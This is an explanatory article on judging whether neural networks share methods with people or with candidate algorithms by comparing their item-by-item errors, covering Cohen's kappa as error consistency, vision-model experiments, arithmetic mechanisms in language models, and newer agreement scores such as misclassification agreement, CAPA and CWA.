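# Comparing neural networks with candidate algorithms by their errors on individual items

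## Why equal accuracy does not mean the same method

To investigate whether two systems solve a task in the same way, researchers can compare the questions each system gets wrong. The systems might be an image-recognition network and a group of human volunteers, two language models, or a neural network and a short written procedure that someone believes the network has learned. Researchers give both systems the same set of questions or stimuli, called items. A system's error profile is the item-by-item record of where it is right or wrong, including its wrong answers if they were recorded.

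The usual way to compare systems is by accuracy, the share of items each gets right, but this discards nearly all of the item-by-item record. Suppose two pupils each solve 80 of 100 addition problems, but one makes mistakes whenever a sum involves carrying a digit, while the other carries correctly but often misreads a 7 as a 1. A teacher who sees only the marks could fairly judge them equally good, but might then make the mistake of giving them the same extra lessons. The teacher could have seen the difference by looking at the marked papers.

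The problem is worse with neural networks, because nobody can read a network's method from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as one can read a computer program. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compare image classifiers with people in *Beyond accuracy* and argue that a finer comparison is most needed when both systems are close to perfect. Two such systems agree on almost every item because both are right, so most of the evidence about how each one works comes from their few errors.

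### Decision rules and strategies

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish two things that "method" can mean here. A decision rule maps every possible input to an output. A strategy, or algorithm, is the procedure that computes this mapping. Different strategies can implement the same decision rule.

Two programs can produce the same output by different methods, as quicksort and mergesort do. Quicksort picks one number from a list, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, and repeats this on each side until the list is sorted. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both return the same sorted list for any input, so an observer who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which program produced them, however many lists there are. A program that shuffles the list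 will usually return something else, which shows that it follows a different decision rule. Similar outputs are therefore necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies.

Errors can reveal more about a method than accuracy does. For example, mergesort and quicksort leave different wrong outputs if they are stopped early while sorting the list 6, 3, 8, 1, 7, 2, 5, 4. Mergesort, stopped just before its last merge, leaves 1, 3, 6, 8, 2, 4, 5, 7, which is two sorted runs side by side. Quicksort, stopped after one pass around the number 6, leaves 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7, with the 6 in its final place and the numbers on either side still unsorted. Each output reflects the procedure that produced it, and recording both only as "wrong" would lose this information.

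Language models also make revealing errors of this kind. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises work by Wen and colleagues on the addition of long numbers, where the models' wrong answers tend to be off by one. Wen and colleagues suggest that noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between one digit and the next. If a model had memorised the sums or guessed at them, there would be no particular reason to expect it to miss by exactly one.

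### Candidate algorithms

A candidate algorithm is an explicit procedure that someone proposes as an account of what a network does. "Explicit" means that a researcher can run the procedure on an item and compare its answer with the network's.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round at 59 as hours wrap round at 12. They worked out two candidate algorithms for this task, both of which start by placing every number at a point on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two input points and reads off the number at the resulting angle, so 10 o'clock plus 3 hours gives 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and the answer depends on which slice of the circle that point falls in.

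Each candidate algorithm can be written as a formula for the score that a network gives to a possible answer c when the inputs are a and b. The network predicts the answer with the highest score.

Clock: score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, and the whole number k determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, so the two formulas give the same answer by different steps, as the two sorting programs do. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. This doesn't change the answer in exact arithmetic, but a real network has limited precision, so it is most likely to get these pairs wrong.

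Zhong and colleagues found that pattern when they reduced one of their networks to a single circle, with accuracy dropping to zero at particular values of a − b. A second network, which differed in having a standard attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions), showed no such dependence after the same treatment. They then compared both formulas with the first network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula was the wrong algorithm for this network but still accounted for about 75%, so a good fit alone is not enough reason to accept a candidate that hasn't been compared with a rival.

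Closely related work supports this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers proposed one algorithm as the universal solution for a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks that had learned the permutation task under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets, which are classes of reorderings that share some feature, such as sending the first object to third place.

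A candidate algorithm is a claim about the steps a network follows, and it does not specify which parts of the network carry them out. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes a procedure called ADA as an algorithm-level hypothesis about how language models learn a concept from a few examples. It leaves the search for the low-level mechanisms that would compute ADA to later work.

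### One general algorithm or a bag of heuristics

A network may also have no single general algorithm for a researcher to find. It may instead use a bag of heuristics, a collection of partial rules that together give mostly right answers.

The phrase "bag of heuristics" became established in language model research through *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". The study replaced the activity of individual components with their activity on a different prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the later layers to produce correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and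 raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single neuron computes 158, but it gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score a little.

To test whether these neurons produce the models' answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On prompts to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from a starting level of 95%, and it fell by less on other prompts. One would expect such a partial drop if several unrelated rules support each answer. The study has two limitations. The researchers point out that their list of heuristic types came from patterns that people could recognise. The models also read several digits together as one unit, and the researchers say the analysis might lead to different conclusions for models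 that read each digit separately. However, a model that reads digits together can still work digit by digit. Baeumel and colleagues, whose work *Close enough?* summarises, found that language models, some of which read a three-digit number as one unit, use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

Later studies have found evidence of both heuristics and more general mechanisms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use a common core of heuristic neurons whether a problem is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed on it in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. By contrast, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports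 a more general mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then maps it onto the twelve months. It uses the same addition step for weekdays and hours. The study traced that step to 28 neurons, and its claims are limited to this model.

The two accounts may be more similar than their labels suggest. The addition step in *Arithmetic in the Wild* depends on features that repeat at fixed periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and a researcher who looked at a single neuron tracking one of these periods could easily take it for a heuristic about remainders. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly argues from the same discovery that a single label such as "addition" suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers find several that interact.

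The distinction still affects which errors to expect. A general algorithm with one fault should fail on a class of items that a researcher can describe beforehand, such as sums with a carry. A bag of heuristics fails wherever its partial rules together favour a wrong answer, which is much harder to predict. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Contrary to their expectation, more heuristics applied on average to the prompts it got wrong, but the heuristics' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on those prompts.

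### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure for comparing two error profiles is observed agreement, the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. It can be very misleading. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland describes one observer who says "no" to all 100 cases without looking at them, and another who says "no" to 80 of them after some thought. The two observers agree on 80% of the cases.

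The remedy is to work out how much agreement would arise anyway. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent of each other, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both be wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Chance agreement is the sum of the two:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced the correction that most researchers now use in 1960, for pairs of human raters who sort the same cases into categories. His coefficient is kappa:

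kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance. The denominator, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, is the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would have achieved. Kappa is therefore 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when two raters agree less often than chance would produce. Geirhos and colleagues applied the coefficient to networks by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, and named the result error consistency.

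If two systems each get 80 of 100 items right, their chance agreement, meaning how often both would be right or both wrong if their errors were independent, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many of the 20 errors each system makes fall on the same items.

| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
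| 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 76 | 16 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

With 16 errors in common, observed agreement is 0.92 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.75. With 4 in common, the systems still agree on 68 items out of 100, which sounds respectable, and kappa is 0: four shared errors are exactly what two unrelated systems of this accuracy would produce on average. Accuracy is 80% in every row. Even the bottom row, where the systems never fail together, shows agreement on well over half the items. (A kappa from only 100 items is also an uncertain estimate, so small differences between such values mean little.)

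Kappa cannot show whether two systems use the same method if either of them never errs. If only one is perfect, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other's accuracy, so kappa is 0 however the imperfect system works. For example, kappa is 0 between a flawless textbook procedure for addition and a network that makes mistakes, even if the network follows the textbook steps with only occasional random departures. If both systems are perfect, as with Quicksort and Mergesort, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

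### Three views of the comparison

Researchers disagree about which feature of the errors matters most. Some count errors on the same items, whatever the wrong answers were, because systems that share a strategy should find the same items hard. Others count identical wrong answers, because two systems may fail on a hard item for unrelated reasons but are less likely to make the same mistake by accident. A third approach is to run the candidate algorithm on each item and test whether the network gives the same answers, including the wrong ones.

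## First view: systems that share a method fail on the same items

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy, so a low score is more informative than a high one. They conclude that two systems work differently if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

### Single trials instead of averages

The idea comes from research on hearing. In 1964 David Green argued that psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. Much of the field predicted only averages, such as the share of sounds that listeners detect. Green called his approach "molecular" psychophysics and the study of averages "molar". He also expected accuracy to stop being a good criterion for comparing models of perception once the models became more advanced. Geirhos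 and colleagues think that image recognition has reached this stage.

A common way to study errors in more detail is the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a system gives each answer for each true category, but it still averages over items. Suppose two networks each look at the same 80 pictures of cats and each call 10 of them dogs. Their confusion matrices are identical for cats, even if they made their mistakes on 20 different pictures. In that case they agree on 60 of the 80 pictures, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and kappa is −0.14. A record of single trials (one trial is one presentation of one item to one observer) shows which pictures each network got wrong.

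Kubilius and colleagues (2016) and Rajalingham and colleagues (2018) had already compared people with networks image by image, but Geirhos and colleagues object that both studies averaged over the human participants before making the comparison. If half the participants recognise an image and half do not, the average is 50%, which describes none of them. The 2016 study also did not correct its score for chance, so the score rises automatically when both systems become more accurate. Geirhos and colleagues instead calculated kappa for each pair of observers, whether people or networks, and then averaged the results.

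### The 2020 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues reused pictures and human answers from an earlier experiment on how people and networks recognise objects. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. The correct answer was the category of the shape. Each person classified 1,280 of these, along with 160 edge images, which look like line drawings, and 160 silhouettes, which show an object as a solid black shape.

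The researchers gave the same pictures to sixteen standard convolutional networks, which process an image by passing small filters over it. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They choose among 1,000 narrow classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each broad category, such as all the breeds of dog, to get an answer from the same 16 options.

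They used such odd pictures for two reasons. People and networks both classify about 96% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare. Artificial stimuli have also been useful before, as when neuroscientists learned a great deal about cells in the visual system by showing animals simple bars.

The networks agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with people, as measured by average kappa on the cue-conflict images. ResNet-50 is one of the sixteen standard networks, and CORnet-S is a seventeenth, which its designers modelled on the primate brain.

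| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest kappa of any two networks, 0.793 on the edge images. They have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Such agreement matters when combining the votes of several networks, because voting corrects few mistakes if the networks all make the same ones.

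Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet agreed more with people on silhouettes, less on ordinary photographs, and no more on cue-conflict or edge images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the networks were far less accurate than people on exactly the images where kappa was lowest. This is a strong objection, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. If a person gets 78% of the images right and a network gets 18%, they must disagree on at least 60% of the images, however similar their methods are. The limit follows from a formula in the paper's own appendix, by which the highest possible observed agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. Applying it to the published accuracies gives the following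 limits for ResNet-50 and a person of average accuracy:

| Images | Average human accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Cue conflict | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Silhouette | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The kappa of 0.068 on cue-conflict images is low next to the human value of 0.331, but it is more than half the maximum possible. On edge images, kappa had to be close to zero. The conclusion that people and networks used different strategies may still be right. A network that gets 18% of the images right where people get 78% is clearly not recognising objects as they do. But the accuracies alone show this, and error consistency adds little to the argument.

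The comparison with ordinary photographs avoids this problem because accuracies were similar. Geirhos and colleagues report that the gap between people and networks was just as large on these images. However, this part of the experiment had only two human observers, and each system made few errors.

Reviewers raised two other objections. One thought it unfair to test networks on kinds of pictures absent from their training, when people see edges and silhouettes throughout their lives. Another questioned inferring strategies from errors, and asked whether people and networks might use similar high-level strategies but have trouble with different images because they represent colour differently at the start of processing.

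### Why CORnet-S mattered

CORnet-S was important because many researchers thought that standard networks lacked recurrence, connections that feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. The brain has many such connections, but ResNet-50 has none, so signals pass through its layers once, from input to output. CORnet-S's developers built recurrence into a compact network and called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that recognises objects.

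They had good grounds for this claim. CORnet-S ranked first on Brain-Score, a platform that scores networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates that look at the same images. *Brain-Score*, the paper that introduced the platform, lists CORnet-S, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101 as the three most brain-like networks. CORnet-S also reproduced the time that monkeys take to recognise different objects.

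CORnet-S, however, made almost the same errors as ResNet-50. Their kappa on the cue-conflict images was 0.711. Both networks got 18% of these images right, so their kappa could have taken any value from slightly below zero to 1, and the objection about accuracy does not apply to this comparison. Both networks also tended to classify objects by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that adding recurrence does not necessarily change how a network behaves.

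The implications for CORnet-S as a model of the brain are less clear. One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that Brain-Score mainly measured how well a network's internal activity matches that of neurons, and that a network could do well on that measure and still give different answers from people. Being the "current best" model also does not make CORnet-S a good one. Geirhos and colleagues argued that an ideal model of object recognition should do well on both neural and behavioural measures, including measures that its designers had not tried to improve.

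Brain-Score later adopted error consistency, so a network's place in the ranking now depends partly on whether it makes the same errors as people. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) lists error consistency among the platform's behavioural benchmarks, which are separate from its neural and engineering benchmarks. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that researchers had been reporting error consistency values without confidence intervals, although the values are typically noisy.

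### The 2021 benchmark

The 2020 experiment covered only one type of network, trained on one set of photographs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended it to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Five of the sets were sketches, edge images, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures in the style of a painting. The other twelve mostly changed images by degrees, for example by adding more and more noise or blur. The researchers collected 85,120 trials from 90 people. An earlier experiment had measured human accuracy on the twelve graded sets, but it had shown different images to different people, so their errors could not be compared image by image.

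The models included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and models trained on up to 940 million images. Some matched or exceeded human accuracy, but their errors still resembled people's errors less than people's errors resembled each other's. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, got 83% of the images right on average, but its kappa with people was only 0.169, about the same as the 0.165 of AlexNet, which was nine years old by then. CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, had the highest kappa, 0.281, compared with 0.208 for ResNet-50.

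The average combines image sets with different results. On five of them (sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than most models, and the models closest to human accuracy also made the most human-like errors. On the other twelve, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not have higher error consistency. Part of this pattern is probably due to the limit that accuracy sets on kappa, since the highest possible kappa rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as it moves far above it.

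The benchmark also helps explain why networks with different designs make such similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks that learn from the same images pick up the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training images but not in general. If so, the training images should matter more than the design. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but learned from the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 that learned from versions of those photographs in the style of paintings. On edge images, kappa was 0.68 with VGG-16 and 0.10 with the other ResNet-50. Kappa was higher with VGG-16 on all five sets they tested, although the difference was small on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67).

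This result suggests that two networks can agree in their errors because they learned from the same data, and that a high kappa between them is weak evidence that their designs are alike. It is still compatible with the claim that they use similar strategies, since a shortcut they share is, in a sense, a shared strategy.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

The figures from 2020 and 2021 describe networks that developers have long since replaced, and more recent studies of their successors have had mixed results.

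*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six new distortions, because the web images used to train models already include ordinary blur and noise. One distortion rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. In a laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 distorted images. The best model was right on 67.5% of the images, the best person on 55.2% and the average person on 47.0%. The models' kappa with people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as in 2021. Li and colleagues concluded that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

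They also found direct signs of a different method. At the highest setting, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, yet some models still classified these images correctly, probably by using what remained of the background. It is hard to say whether a kappa of 0.4 is low, because each person saw different images. With only one human answer per image, we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

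*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes this comparison for models on a different task, Gestalt grouping. This is the way people see separate elements as belonging together, for example because they are close to each other. The average kappa between pairs of the ten human observers was 0.489, but the 45 pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The strongest frontier models reached 0.54 to 0.59.

The study scored each model against the average of the ten observers, which may be easier to match than one person with individual quirks. The models' scores therefore don't show that they are more human than people. The person who agreed best with the panel reached 0.616, so on this task the best models resembled the panel about as closely as its most typical members did. The same models may not do equally well on distorted photographs, where the comparison in *LAION-C* used older systems.

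*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy on the 2021 benchmark approaches 100%. The benchmark therefore becomes less useful for comparing methods as models improve.

### Why only right and wrong count

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer a system gives. Geirhos and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any two "decision makers", whether people, animals or algorithms, and in any field, including hearing and vision. Recording only right and wrong makes this possible. The researcher gives both systems the same items, marks the answers, and calculates the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies. The calculation is the same whether there are 16 possible answers or 1,000.

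A measure that compared the answers themselves would require both systems to choose from the same set of answers. The chance of both giving the same wrong answer would depend on the number of options and on how often each system chose each one, so kappa values would be harder to compare between tasks with different numbers of options.

This limitation is clearest for cue-conflict images. Suppose a picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network that follows texture answers "elephant", and a person who sees the picture too briefly answers "dog". Error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. It would count the same agreement if both had answered "elephant", though that would be much better evidence that they erred for the same reason.

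## Second view: what matters is giving the same wrong answer

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, object that error consistency discards useful evidence by ignoring which wrong answer a system gave. Whether a system gets an item right depends heavily on the item. Almost any system will misclassify a badly blurred photograph, so two systems with nothing in common will both fail on it. Their specific wrong answers tell us more about how each one works. Xu and colleagues imagine two equally accurate classifiers, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes bears for books.

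They compare this with a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding of the course, but the questions may also be ambiguous, and many students may misread them in the same way. Any score based on shared wrong answers has to allow for this second possibility.

Identical mistakes can also point to a connection between models that their accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both failed on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of these they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*,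 had already used correlations between wrong answers to build a taxonomy of language models.

### Scoring the wrong answers

In a made-up example, two image classifiers, P and Q, label the same 24 pictures: six cats, six dogs, six foxes and six wolves. Each classifier gets 12 right. They are both right on 6 pictures and both wrong on 6, and only one of them is right on the remaining 12. Observed agreement is therefore 12/24, or 0.5, and chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.5. Error consistency is 0, so P and Q look unrelated if we only consider which pictures they get wrong.

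These are the six pictures that both get wrong:

| Picture | Shows | P's answer | Q's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wolf | dog | dog |
| 2 | wolf | dog | dog |
| 3 | fox | dog | dog |
| 4 | fox | dog | dog |
| 5 | fox | dog | cat |
| 6 | wolf | cat | dog |

Xu and colleagues calculate misclassification agreement from these joint errors alone. It is Cohen's kappa again, but applied to the labels the systems chose. The observed agreement is the share of joint errors where both systems gave the same wrong label, here 4/6, or 0.667. For the chance agreement, they multiply the two systems' frequencies for each label within the joint errors and add up the products. P and Q each answer "dog" five times out of six and "cat" once, so chance agreement is 5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.722. Misclassification agreement is (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or −0.20.

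The score is negative, even though P and Q gave the same wrong answer four times out of six, because two classifiers that answer "dog" this often would be expected to match even more often by chance. If P and Q had each answered "dog" three times and "cat" three times, and matched on four pictures, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and misclassification agreement 0.33.

Class-level error similarity, the second measure from Xu and colleagues, compares the kinds of mistake that two systems make without asking whether they make them on the same items. It uses all the errors of each system, including those on items that the other got right. For each true class, the researcher counts how often a system gave each wrong label, adds 0.5 to every count so that none is zero, and converts the counts to proportions. The distance between the two systems' proportions a and b for that class is the Jensen–Shannon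 divergence, where m is the average of a and b:

divergence = ½ Σ a ln(a/m) + ½ Σ b ln(b/m)

The sum runs over the labels. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researcher adds up the divergences for all classes, giving more weight to classes with more errors, and converts the total into a similarity:

class-level error similarity = 1 / (1 + weighted total of the divergences)

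Suppose P's 12 errors are three wolves and three foxes called dogs, one wolf and one fox called cats, two cats called dogs, and two dogs called wolves. Suppose Q makes the same number of each kind of error, which is compatible with the table above. Every divergence is then 0 and the similarity is 1, the highest possible value, even though half of each system's errors are on pictures that the other got right.

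Researchers need only confusion matrices to compute the score, so they can include old studies that never published individual answers. However, Xu and colleagues give two ways to weight the classes, and the size of the score depends on which one is used. Their main formula weights each class by its number of errors, whereas their appendix divides these weights by the total number of errors. If Q had called one wolf a dog and three wolves cats, the similarity would fall from 1 to 0.65 with the first method but only to 0.98 with the second.

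### How the image scores compare with internal similarity

Xu and colleagues tested both measures on 14 of the 17 image sets from the 2021 benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues, on a collection of difficult natural photographs called ImageNet-A, and on two sets of videos of people cooking and doing other kitchen work. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common method, to measure how similar the activations of pairs of networks were on the same inputs. If similar errors indicate similar processing, pairs with similar errors should also have a high CKA.

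On most image sets, pairs of networks with higher CKA also tended to have higher misclassification agreement. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.87 for pictures in the style of paintings, 0.73 for ImageNet-A and 0.89 for one of the video sets. It was only 0.08 for ordinary colour photographs, where the networks were right 98% of the time and had few joint errors to compare. The correlation between class-level error similarity and CKA was 0.87 on ImageNet-A but 0.08 on the other video set, probably because a few classes dominated the result there.

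Error consistency, the simpler score, correlated more closely with CKA than misclassification agreement did on 13 of the 17 sets in the study's results. Misclassification agreement did better on sketches, painting-style images, ImageNet-A and one video set. Because the study had no recordings of brain activity, all of these comparisons are between pairs of networks, and they don't test whether shared wrong answers reveal similar processing in a person and a network.

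Error consistency and misclassification agreement measure different things. They tended to rise and fall together within each image set, but their correlation across all the altered images was slightly negative (−0.23). Many pairs with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement came from heavily distorted images, where both systems were often wrong but gave different answers. On ImageNet-A, misclassification agreement and CKA both separated Inception from the other convolutional networks more clearly than error consistency did.

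On the painting-style images, pairs of people had lower misclassification agreement than most pairs of networks, although their error consistency did not show the same gap. Xu and colleagues suggest that people guess when a distorted image shows almost nothing recognisable. Two people who guess will often give different answers, and misclassification agreement is especially sensitive to this because it uses only the items that both got wrong.

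### Using probabilities

Misclassification agreement requires labels that mean the same thing on every item, as "dog" does. Option C in a multiple-choice test is a different answer on each question, and the order of the options is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to correct for how often a language model chooses C overall.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a score for this case, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Language models can report a probability for every option, and CAPA uses all of these probabilities. On one item, the observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random according to its own probabilities:

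observed agreement = average over items of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, and the sum runs over the item's options. For the chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options for an item:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

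The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option, if each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then follows from the usual formula for kappa.

If a study recorded only the chosen answers, the researcher gives the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. P and Q both got 6 of the 24 pictures right and gave the same wrong answer on 4, so their observed agreement is then 10/24, or 0.417. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 0.333. CAPA is therefore slightly positive, at 0.13, whereas the misclassification agreement for the same answers was −0.20.

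Goel and colleagues support the change with an extreme case. They claim that two models that are always wrong, even in different ways, have an error consistency of 1. But the formula is undefined when both accuracies are 0, because observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero, as it is for two perfect systems. Setting the value to 1 isn't a natural choice either, because models that are almost always wrong can have very different error consistencies. If each model gets exactly one of 100 questions right, error consistency is 1 when it is the same question and −0.01 when the questions are different.

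However, their objection holds for less extreme cases. Two models that fail on the same 50 of 100 four-option questions have an error consistency of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option, in which case their CAPA is 0.25. For two models that are always wrong and always differ, CAPA is defined and equals −0.5 with four options.

The probabilities also affect the score when two models choose the same answers. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.8 on the other, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose the first option each time and are right once. Error consistency is 1, but CAPA is 0.21 because the models are far from certain.

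CAPA can be 0 even when a model is compared with itself. This happens, for example, if the model always gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest equally. Its observed agreement with itself is then 0.36 + 3 × (0.4/3)², or 0.413, which is also its chance agreement. A CAPA of 0 is correct for sampled answers, because two runs of such a model would make unrelated errors. But both runs use the same procedure, so a low CAPA can mean either that two models work differently or that both are uncertain.

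### Sampling several answers

CAPA also gives credit for agreement on correct answers, and its chance term allows for this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead leave out every case in which both models are right. They were interested in systems that use several models as a safeguard against each other's mistakes. Such a safeguard fails when the models make the same mistake, and their score, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), measures how often this happens:

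CWA = pairs of answers that are the same and wrong / pairs of answers with at least one wrong

Each model answered every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Suppose P labels a picture of a wolf "dog" three times, "cat" once and "wolf" once, while Q labels it "dog" twice and "wolf" three times. Both say "dog" in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Both are right in 1 × 3 = 3 of the 25 pairs, which leaves 22 with at least one error, so CWA for this picture is 6/22, or 0.27. Keeping only each model's most frequent answer would record "dog" for P and "wolf" for Q, and would miss that both models repeatedly mislabel the wolf as a dog.

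With the single answers from the earlier example, P and Q share 4 wrong answers on 18 pictures that at least one of them got wrong, so CWA is 0.222. To find out how much of this is chance, Tieman and Markou use the other models in the study. For each question that both models in a pair sometimes get wrong, they take the wrong answers of all the remaining models and calculate how often two of these answers match. The average of these matching rates is h. If the two models are wrong at rates w₁ and w₂, the expected value of CWA is:

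expected CWA = w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂) × h

The fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is. For P and Q it is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Suppose other models made ten errors on each of the six pictures, five of them "dog", three "cat" and two the remaining label. Then h is 0.31, the expected CWA is 0.104, and the corrected score is 0.13. If nine of the ten errors were "dog" and P's and Q's answers stayed the same, h would be 0.8, the expected CWA 0.267, and the corrected score −0.06.

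### What should count as chance

The scores treat the same 24 pictures very differently:

| Score | How it allows for accidental matches | Observed | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | ignores which wrong answer was given | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Misclassification agreement | uses each system's own label frequencies | 0.667 | 0.722 | −0.20 |
| CAPA | spreads errors evenly over the wrong options | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.13 |
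| CWA, others' errors mixed | uses the other models' wrong answers | 0.222 | 0.104 | 0.13 |
| CWA, others mostly say "dog" | uses the other models' wrong answers | 0.222 | 0.267 | −0.06 |
| Class-level error similarity | makes no correction | | | 1.00 |

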